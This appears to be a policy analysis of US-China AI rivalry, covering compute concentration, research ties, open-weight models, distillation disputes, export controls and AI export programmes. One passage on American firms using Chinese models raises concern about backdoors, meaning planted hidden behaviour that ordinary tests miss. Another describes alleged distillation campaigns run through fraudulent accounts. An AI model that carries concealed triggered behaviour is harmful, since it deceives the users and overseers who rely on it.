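Between the second row and the third, the score rises from 1.7 to 2.0, which would indicate a more bipolar world, even though the second power's share falls from a fifth of the leader's to a seventh. The fourth row also scores 2.0, although it has no second power. The Cold War, the standard example of bipolarity, scores only 1.7 when the calculation includes just the two superpowers.

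This happens because squaring gives disproportionate weight to the largest share. In the third row, the leader's 70% contributes 0.49 of the 0.504 total, and all the other shares together add only 0.014.

Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, explains that concentration combines two things, the number of major powers and the inequality among them. The formula can be rewritten to show both:

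effective number = n / (1 + c²)

Here n is the number of countries and c is the standard deviation of their shares divided by the average share. The second row has 7 countries and a denominator of 4.1, and the third has 12 countries and a denominator of 6.0. Power is more unequal in the third row, but the additional small countries more than cancel that out.

*Concentration, Polarity, and the Distribution of Power* (Mansfield, 1993) advises scholars who looked only at polarity to consider concentration too. With AI compute, the greater risk is looking only at concentration and wrongly concluding from a score of 2 that there are two powers.

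### Could Taiwan, Europe or Google be a third power?

Taiwan's place in the table and the industry's reliance on Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory do not fit easily with a count of only two powers. Winter-Levy and Leicht think a country has most leverage when the great powers can neither copy what it supplies nor find a way around it. Their example is ASML, whose machines and expertise every advanced chip factory needs continuously. India's large stores of professional-services data are a weaker asset because India could lose its leverage once it sold them. Japan and South Korea are also strong in the robotics and advanced manufacturing that the United States needs to compete with Chinese industry.

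These countries have something like a veto, since they could bring AI development elsewhere close to a halt, but it is hard to use freely when Washington has a say in ASML's exports. They don't count as AI powers because they cannot yet build frontier or near-frontier AI and run it on a large scale, as the two leaders can. Self-sufficiency is a worse test, because the United States cannot make its own leading AI chips in quantity either, and no country would pass.

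The Gulf states have plenty of money and energy, but they need American permission to buy the chips. Marina Zhang, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), describes how Washington agreed in May 2025 to supply the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which promised in return to build data centres to American technology standards. Britain, which has close ties to the American AI industry, is similarly exposed. According to Winter-Levy and Leicht, Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 because of a dispute over food safety standards.

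Europe seems to have a better claim to be a third AI power, since the EU as a whole is rich and has many researchers. But Winter-Levy and Leicht judge that France, the European country most openly seeking AI independence, lacks the energy, compute and talent to reach the frontier. They also see a risk that a country trying to get there will spend too little and end up stuck in an unprofitable second tier.

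A more basic objection to treating every other country as far behind is that governments can download open-weight models and keep them. Winter-Levy and Leicht write that countries cannot stockpile AI, because every query to a frontier system needs live access to someone else's infrastructure, but this is true only of closed models. Späth describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models catch up with the frontier within months, keeping good AI within reach of second-tier states. The world could then be bipolar in making the best models but much less so in using AI. How much bipolarity in making models matters depends on how much a country loses by using a model that is six months or a year old. Winter-Levy and Leicht agree that a middle power's prospects depend mainly on this.

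Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that technology companies and middle powers will try to build AI outside the rivalry between the great powers. Some companies have the resources to do so. Google alone owned nearly twice as much compute at the end of 2025 as China had by the fullest count. Governments also rely on companies in war. Späth reports that in February 2026 a Pentagon system using Anthropic's Claude and Palantir software helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours.

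CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* leaves open whether companies or the state should govern AI, though it expresses little doubt that the Communist Party is in charge in China. American companies are more independent, but Nvidia still needed Trump's approval to sell the H200 to Chinese customers. A company that needs its government's permission to choose its customers is part of that country's power, not a separate power. This could change if a company's unreleased AI became so capable that officials could no longer judge what they were regulating.

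### Which countries' researchers work with whom

If two powers dominate AI, we might expect other countries to align with one or the other. Zhang thinks they are already doing so, and that staying non-aligned is "becoming untenable". Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, looked for this pattern in science. They collected nearly 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, and 1.2 million other papers that cite them. For each year they recorded how often researchers in each pair of countries wrote papers together or cited one another.

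Raw totals would mostly have shown which countries publish a lot. In 2021 Italian researchers wrote 198 papers with French colleagues and Tunisians wrote only 52, but those 52 made up 15% of Tunisia's joint papers, while the 198 were 5% of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore generated 500 random networks for each year. In these, every country kept about the same number of partners and the same volume of joint work or citations, but the links between countries were otherwise random. They then calculated a score for each pair:

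z = (actual number − average number in the random networks) / standard deviation

A score above 2 means that two countries work together much more than their size and habits would predict.

Ties between the United States and China have weakened by this measure since 2000. The two countries have written more papers together than any other pair since 2008, but the number of joint papers grew more slowly than their rising output would predict. From 2017 to 2021 the United States had strong ties with 46 countries and China with only 17, mostly neighbours or old partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam.

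Among the 30 countries that publish the most AI research, the long-term trends were:

| Trend, 2000 to 2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | Britain, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

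AI research appears to have two centres but not two closed blocs. Six of the leading countries moved closer to both the United States and China, and Gallo and colleagues suggest that India may be becoming a centre of its own. China's pull also extends beyond its 17 strong ties.

However, the table shows only the direction in which countries were moving. India moved away from the United States but still worked with it more than chance would predict. Taiwan and South Korea moved towards China in research while supplying American companies with chips and memory, so joint papers are a poor guide to which power a country's industry is aligned with. A few results also depend on the method. In a second version of the analysis, Australia moved closer to both powers and Russia moved away from the United States.

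The AI papers in the study end in 2021, before ChatGPT and before the American chip controls of October 2022. Zhang is writing about chips and technical standards in 2025, so she could be right that countries now face more pressure to choose. But the study shows that for two decades many of them didn't have to choose.

### Are two AI powers safer than several?

Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. The number of relationships to watch rises from one with two powers to ten with five. Uncertainties about who is stronger "multiply as numbers grow" (Waltz 2000), and it becomes hard to judge how well an alliance would hold together.

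Other scholars dispute this. Lind cites Barry Posen's description of bipolarity as "a system of chronic overreaction", because each superpower is obsessed with what the other is doing, and William Wohlforth's argument that a single dominant power is safest of all. Historical studies don't settle the question. Mansfield found that wars were most frequent when power was moderately concentrated, rather than very concentrated or widely spread. Wayman found that twentieth-century wars were smaller when two states held most of the power, but more likely when countries had formed two opposing alliances. The alliance pattern did not hold in the nineteenth century, but if it holds for AI, two leading powers would be less worrying than the two hardened blocs that Zhang describes.

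Waltz's reasoning also assumes that two powers can judge each other's strength reasonably well, which is harder with AI than with missiles. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and analysts can estimate the computing power inside, but the images don't show better training methods or unreleased models. Even the number of smuggled chips in China is uncertain by a factor of more than five. With this much hidden, a relationship between two powers could be harder to manage than several relationships in which all the powers can count each other's weapons.

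A defender of Waltz could answer that nuclear weapons still make war between the two countries unthinkable, whatever either knows about the other's AI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* warns that a superintelligence might weaken that deterrent, and that China might attack American data centres first if it thought one was close. A lead of a few months probably wouldn't let the United States disable China's nuclear forces, but Chinese planners might not be sure of that.

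Powell (1996) gives a reason to worry more about how fast power shifts than about the number of powers. In his model, the chance of war depends on the mismatch between the existing division of benefits and the distribution of power. A country that has grown stronger but gained nothing from it may expect to do better by fighting. On this view, two powers could be quite safe while the balance between them is settled, but in danger if it shifts faster than they can renegotiate. METR's 3.6-month doubling time for software tasks is a poor measure of national power, but at that pace a one-year agreement like the Busan truce would have to last through more than three doublings.

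## How AI know-how passes between the two countries

How fast the balance of AI power between the US and China shifts depends partly on how quickly each learns what the other knows. Each country has to make, buy or smuggle every chip it uses, but know-how can pass between them through research papers, published models, the answers models give their users, engineers' memories or stolen drives.

### Research papers and the people who write them

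A published paper immediately gives every reader a new method and evidence that it works. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that let developers train neural networks with many more layers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses this example to show how an American company's investment in China changed AI everywhere. The design would be hard to credit to either country alone.

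Chinese companies now publish more about their methods than the leading American ones do. One of Chan's examples is DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about 5 billion comparisons for a text of 100,000 tokens. If the model compared each token with only the 2,000 most relevant earlier ones, it would need about 200 million comparisons, plus a smaller amount of computation to choose those tokens. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has adopted DeepSeek's method, and American companies are free to do the same. At the frontier, more know-how may well pass through papers from China to the United States than the other way.

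Papers usually leave out the training data, the experiments that failed and the practical knowledge of how to keep thousands of chips working together for months. Researchers who change employers take much of this with them. Kai-Fu Lee, the first head of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. But most of the leading Chinese researchers who move to the United States seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 who were at American institutions in 2019, and 87 were still at one in 2025. Those who leave also can't take the chips or the rest of their team with them, and what they know goes out of date within months.

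Both governments have restricted this movement. In May 2020 Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Universities may also ask American academics to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and the list of export-controlled goods and technologies.

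Joint research has continued despite this, including research on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and that it stayed ahead through 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Safety research can also pass on capability. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both safer and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues therefore look for topics that reveal little sensitive information, such as methods for checking that a country is keeping an agreement. They cite the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

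### Did export controls make Chinese AI more open?

An open-weight release passes on much more than a paper because users immediately get the trained model, though not the means to train the next version. Most Chinese AI developers publish their weights, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), while most of the best American models are closed.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues examined whether American restrictions contributed to this. They combined Chinese policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, American patents and records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They compared the number of GitHub "forks", which are copies programmers make of someone else's project to use or change it, in the weeks before and after four American policy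 events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

Forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The difference is about one extra copy of each project every seven or eight weeks, and it was largest around the time of the chip controls.

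Jin and colleagues guessed who was Chinese from the time of day, which is the weak point of their study. They counted every fork up to hour 17 as Chinese and every later one as American. If these hours are in universal time, as GitHub's public records are, the "Chinese" hours run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, but they also include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. The "Chinese" period covers 18 hours and the "American" one six, so if people forked projects evenly around the clock, an equal percentage rise everywhere would look three times as large in the Chinese figures. The rise in the Chinese figures was actually 12 times as large as in the American ones, so there probably was a real difference, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

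Jin and colleagues claim only that the controls and the openness are associated. They are right to be careful, because China's government was already encouraging open collaboration in 2015 and wrote open source into its national plan in 2021, before the first of the four events. Other news also came out close to those events. DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and that release would have sent programmers to GitHub anyway.

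Jin and colleagues also report that Chinese researchers turned towards efficiency after the 2022 controls. However, they measured this by subtracting the number of American papers from the number of Chinese ones, so the difference would grow even if China were publishing more papers on every topic.

The controls could still have made Chinese companies more open. A company without enough chips to serve its customers can publish its model's weights and let customers find their own chips. But a little-known company also has good reason to give its model away to attract users, and Meta published the weights of its Llama models even though it had no such shortage. A better test would compare Chinese companies that lost access to many chips with those that lost access to few. Without that comparison, the controls probably strengthened a policy that China had already chosen.

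The study has stronger evidence on how models are used after release. Among 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models on a public leaderboard, the best versions adapted by users repeatedly matched or beat the originals, especially among small models. Chinese developers also made heavy use of American open models, so each country uses the other's weights. Researchers at American companies mention Qwen and DeepSeek in their papers, but the two names almost never appear in American patents. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies are reluctant to name Chinese models in legal documents and use these models more than the patents suggest.

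### American companies that build on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of an investigation into this use. They obtained documents from three companies, which Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes in detail:

- **Airbnb** runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
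- **DoorDash**, a food delivery company, has put 25 Chinese model families to use at a cost of at least $5,000 each. It estimates that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, would take six months. It could drop most of the others almost immediately.
- **Anysphere**, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.

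The chairs call these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026), so the cases don't show how common the practice is. Sales figures don't show it either, because Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing.

The security argument rests on a comparison with Huawei. In 2012 another House committee warned that Huawei's equipment threatened American networks, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) argue in their foreword that Chinese AI models will be harder to remove than network equipment, since a company can download one, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. They also worry about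 hidden behaviour that ordinary tests would miss. Among other things, they recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and requiring an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

The best reply is that nobody can withdraw a model that someone else has downloaded. A telephone company with Huawei equipment needs Huawei for repairs and updates, but Airbnb's copy of Qwen would keep working even if Alibaba cut off contact. The chairs accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Beijing could withhold future versions, and has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, but a company that can switch models within six months would lose little.

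This reply answers the worry about dependence better than the worry about hidden behaviour. If a Chinese developer or an intruder planted a flaw in a model, nobody could recall every copy. The chairs have only thin evidence that this has happened at the three companies, though a bill of materials would be useful even if it never happens. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the inquiry political and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are probably right about the costs, because the chairs found no American open model that matched the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility.

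### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token w a probability p(w), and the student gives it a probability q(w). Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

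loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w),

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. An outsider usually sees only the text that the teacher produces, not the probabilities behind it, and so needs many answers to learn the same thing.

Training a model (the student) on answers from a stronger one (the teacher) takes little compute because it avoids most of the search for good answers. If the student can solve a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, its developer needs 1,000 attempts, on average, to get one correct solution to train on. With a teacher that succeeds half the time, the developer needs an average of two.

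Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, so the student learns only about the kinds of question its developer asks. The answers don't reveal the teacher's parameters, training code or data. The student also has to be capable already, because distillation can't replace the first stage of training, which takes tens of trillions of tokens. Anthropic's first accusation of distillation, in February 2026, concerned 16 million exchanges. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of even a ten-trillion-token training set. Distilled answers matter most in later training, where developers use much less data.

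### What American companies and officials alleged in 2026

- **23 February:** In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers.
- **22 July:** Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, as Chow reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026).
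- **8 September:** Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named six Chinese companies. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and thought Beijing probably knew about it.
- **10 September:** Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi of misusing their own users' data, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).
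- **30 September:** News emerged that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, in a report by Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the agencies' charges, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). But Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered Kratsios by joking that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went on sale on 1 July and Kimi K3 came out on 15 July. Shen reports this in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) and also quotes experts who say that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output.

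China's commerce ministry calls distillation a common and neutral technique and says some American companies, which it did not name, have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anysphere's use of Moonshot's model is not comparable to the conduct alleged in the American charges, because Moonshot had published the weights for others to build on.

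### Which of the allegations hold up?

A commentary on Huxiu, *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), argues that Anthropic uses the label "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking a contract, opening fake accounts, and sending users' data abroad. These are worth assessing separately, because any one of them could be true or harmful without the others.

Chinese companies have very likely trained their models on the outputs of American models. Anthropic says it traced some of the fake accounts used for this to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that other companies saw the same activity. Chan notes that OpenAI and Google have documented similar campaigns. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so this use would have broken its rules even without fake accounts. But outsiders cannot inspect the account records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

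In a separate charge about user data, Anthropic alleges that Chinese companies secretly sent customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own, exposing military and government information, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). If the allegation is true, Chinese secrets reached an American company.

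The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is much weaker. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000, or less than 1%, of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the original R1, which first surprised Washington, could not have been distilled from GPT-5. Chan told Congress that distillation gives only limited help, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in the Chinese papers.

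Xian's joke doesn't settle the matter either. Two weeks is too short to train Kimi K3 from scratch, but it could be long enough to add Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Fable 5 may therefore have improved Kimi K3, but it can't have been its main source.

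Chinese developers can also buy some of the same knowledge legally. The House chairs want more scrutiny of American companies that sell them labelled training data.

### What a thief could take

Kratsios called distillation "stealing", and Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called it a "heist". But neither accused Moonshot of taking Claude's weights, which would be much more serious. Someone who stole the weights would have the whole model at once, including whatever its owner had chosen not to sell. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need chips to run it, and the copy would become outdated like any other model.

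In the clearest public case, a San Francisco jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing documents containing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres. Such documents can save years of design work, but a company still needs factories to make the chips. In written testimony to the House in April, Mahmood described an "illicit, state-backed campaign" to take American AI technology. One conviction doesn't show how large such a campaign is, and successful thefts may never become public.

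### Is secrecy making the American lead longer?

A rival can catch up by learning from a model after its release or by working out the method alone. If the leader keeps a new model in-house for h months, the rival needs c months to learn from it after release, and it would need d months to get there alone, the lead lasts for

min(d, h + c) months.

If a rival can copy a model six months after its release, or match it independently nine months after it is built, keeping the model in-house for three months extends the lead from six months to nine. Keeping it in-house for a year adds nothing more, because the rival will already have matched it. News that an advance is possible also shortens the time a rival needs to make it independently, as happened with OpenAI's o1. To get the full benefit of secrecy, a company would have to hide the achievement as well as the method.

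One case from 2026 suggests that d can be short. In the spring, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. About five months later, the House chairs report, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model was comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattack tools. They conclude that nobody can assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. The comparison covers one ability and rests on one evaluation. Zhipu may also have learned from later American models that were on sale, but keeping Mythos Preview off the market did not secure a long lead.

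Chinese companies have not clearly become slower at matching public American models. Mahmood put them about seven months behind in April, within the range of three to nine months for December. The gap in test scores did widen in the autumn, but more chips and AI's growing help with research could explain that just as well as secrecy. Secrecy is more likely to be lengthening the American lead in unreleased models, probably by months rather than years, and American companies can use those models for their own research.

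## Whose AI the rest of the world uses

Washington and Beijing both want other countries to build on their AI. The United States mostly sells chips, cloud services and closed models, while Chinese companies give models away and sell services around them. A model that an American company keeps for internal use can speed up that company's research, but nobody abroad can come to depend on it.

### What a supplier gets out of it

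The most obvious gain from supplying AI to other countries is money. Under a deal from November 2026, Qatar may buy "tens of billions of dollars" worth of American chips, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). A supplier also gets to shape how other countries build AI. Trump's executive order of July 2025 aims to get the world to adopt American "technologies, standards, and governance models", as quoted by CyberScoop. Once a country's engineers have learned one supplier's tools, it is easiest to buy from that supplier again.

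Suppliers can gain data, since whatever a customer types into a closed model passes through the supplier's computers. A government whose companies supply something essential can also ask for political favours or threaten to cut off the supply.

How much money, data or leverage a supplier gets depends heavily on what it supplies. Alibaba gets none of these from Airbnb's use of Qwen, only a good advertisement and perhaps a better chance of selling something later.

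### How hard is it to leave?

Lock-in is the cost of changing supplier, and it varies a lot between the layers of the AI stack.

| Layer | What a buyer has to do to switch | What the supplier can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Test and adapt another model | Future versions |
| Closed model | The same, and sign up with another company | Access, immediately |
| Cloud | Move the data and rewrite software that relies on the provider's own tools | Access, immediately |
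| Chips | Buy new ones and adapt the software to them | New chips, repairs and updates |

DoorDash's estimates suggest that replacing a model takes about six months at most. Replacing chips costs much more. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* prices 50,000 Nvidia H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each, so the chips in an eight-chip server cost $200,000. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and adapting it to Huawei's less reliable tools takes skilled work.

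But this lock-in is limited because chips go out of date. CSIS cites an estimate that their performance doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a new chip is about 4.3 times as fast as one from four years earlier, so a data centre's owner will probably want to replace its chips anyway. Changing supplier at that point adds mainly software costs. But that is also when a government that controls exports of the newest chips has the most leverage.

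Lock-in at one layer of the AI stack doesn't necessarily spread to the next. A data centre full of Nvidia chips can run Chinese models such as Qwen, so selling American hardware doesn't guarantee that anyone will use American models on it. This weakens the idea of a world running on one country's stack.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its critics

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a worldwide rule on who could have American AI chips. It was called the AI Diffusion Rule, diffusion here meaning the spread of chips and models from one country to another. It had three tiers:

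| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Switzerland, the UAE and Yemen | 49,901 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

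There were important exceptions. A buyer in Tier 2 could buy up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, which didn't count towards the national cap. A Tier 2 company that met strict security conditions could have up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027. American companies could apply for a general authorisation to build abroad, as long as they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

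The caps would have allowed the same amount of computing power as chips improved, but that amount would have become a smaller share of the world total. A national quota was 0.3% of the total at the end of 2025. If the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the same quota will be less than 0.03% at the end of 2027. CSIS argues that the caps would have shrunk as chips improved, because 50,000 H100s are equivalent to only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, but this confuses the number of chips with their computing power.

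The main criticism was that the rule would push buyers towards China. CSIS thought Tier 2 countries would first try to get into Tier 1, but that some might jointly build a modest AI stack free of American control. It also noted that the rule restricted exports of the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. This gave countries that wanted to escape American controls a reason to use open-weight models, and China publishes many of the best ones.

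Nobody can check these predictions, because the United States never enforced the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The criticism looks exaggerated for chips. All the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, would fill the quotas of fewer than 18 countries, and Chinese companies are already short of chips. The criticism is more convincing for models, which China can supply to any number of countries at once. Some countries might also have accepted worse Chinese chips for a few years if they thought Washington meant to hold them back permanently.

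Trump's officials considered a tiered rule of their own. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a leaked draft with stricter checks for larger purchases. A project with more than 200,000 Nvidia GB300s would have needed security assurances from the host government and a "matching investment" in American AI. The administration withdrew the draft in March 2026, after a White House official told Axios that it didn't reflect Trump's views. Its deals with the Gulf states have somewhat similar terms.

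### The American offer: a menu and a club

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, is meant to attract buyers rather than restrict them. Groups of companies propose a "full-stack" package of hardware, data, models, security and applications. They had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 winners in November. The program is now called American SI Exports because the administration has officially replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

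American diplomats will offer these packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The companies get faster export licence reviews and priority when they seek federal financing. A second phase, which opened on 30 November, lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering every layer.

Inclusion in the program does not guarantee sales. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the program could end up approving "deals industry would pursue anyway". For example, Salesforce, the American business-software company and one of the 33, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Faster licences and cheaper finance could still win customers who would otherwise have bought Chinese technology or nothing at all,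 so new contracts are the number to watch.

Pax Silica, the other half of the American offer, is a partnership of governments that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries founded it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026 (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). Qatar and the UAE were the first to join after the founders (Hudson Institute, 2026), and the EU followed in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

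Fear of China has helped the US recruit allies. Helberg, the American official in charge, says China's controls on minerals put allies "on alert" (quoted in Seth, 2026, *Can the US and its allies break China’s grip on rare earths*).

Washington also uses the partnership to spread its views on regulation. By August, 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes what appears to be this statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict rules.

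Fewer countries have joined the part aimed most directly at China. In November 2026 the United States and nine others signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. The signatories include India, Singapore and the UAE but not the EU (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle".

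Pax Silica has also met opposition in the Philippines, a partner country. Tens of thousands of people there have protested against a planned technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

### The Chinese offer: free models and paid help

Chinese companies give away their models to attract developers, then charge for integration and support, as Brookings explains. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are also expanding their cloud services abroad, particularly in emerging markets. Giving models away fits the Chinese government's message. Its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan promotes cross-border open-source collaboration and shared AI resources, Jin and colleagues note, and Xi called for more openness and sharing at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

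A country can download Qwen without promising to invest in China or letting anyone inspect its data centres, which makes it attractive to a government that resents being in Washington's second tier.

China's free models earn it no direct revenue and give it little leverage. Selling cloud services and hardware would make other countries more dependent on China, but Huawei has few chips to spare for export.

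China may care less about this than an American company would. If developers everywhere use Chinese models, American companies find it harder to charge high prices, and the US government loses some of its power to decide who gets good AI.

### Downloads, cloud sales and chips

Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In early 2026, developers there also uploaded more new models adapted from Chinese originals than from American ones, Brookings reports.

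Downloads are a poor measure of use. Airbnb could download Qwen once and use it to answer customers for months. Another company's test system might download a model 500 times a month without any customer using it. Hugging Face would record 500 times as many downloads for the second company. The site also has no download figures for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their developers don't publish the weights. Its figures show only who leads among open-weight models, and American companies sell most of their AI in closed form.

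On the other hand, the Hugging Face figures probably understate total downloads of Chinese models, because China blocks the site and many Chinese developers use one run by Alibaba instead. China's lead on Hugging Face therefore probably reflects interest from foreign developers.

Router services, such as OpenRouter, provide another measure. They pass developers' requests on to any of hundreds of models and publish how much text each one handles. This is closer to actual use than download counts are, but router users tend to compare prices and switch often, which favours cheap models. A bank that buys directly from Microsoft or a company that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't appear in the data.

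Jin and colleagues have better data on American and Chinese developers. Both groups took up major open models at similar rates just after release, but use levelled off sooner among the Americans. In their research papers, companies show a modest preference for models from their own country. These findings are of little help in predicting choices in Brazil or Indonesia, where developers have no leading domestic model to prefer.

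The American lead is much clearer in cloud computing and chips. The three biggest American cloud companies hold more than half the market by spending, a measure that gives less weight to cheap Chinese services than a count of customers would. Most AI chips are also American designs, so a developer in a third country might well be running a Chinese model on American chips.

### Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates

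Malaysia buys its AI equipment mostly from American companies and rents much of it to Chinese ones. Its data-centre capacity was 100 megawatts in 2023, and in early 2025 CSIS cited a projection that it would reach about 3,500 megawatts by 2027. Nvidia had a $4.3 billion partnership with the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, and Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts, or 18% of the projected total.

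Selling compute to Chinese companies suited Malaysian data centres and their customers, but not the American officials who wanted to keep advanced chips away from China. Since November 2026, Malaysian companies without an American parent have needed an American licence to import these chips. Data centres also need a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of compute. Malaysia could therefore lose its biggest Chinese customers, even though it broke no rule in force when it built the capacity.

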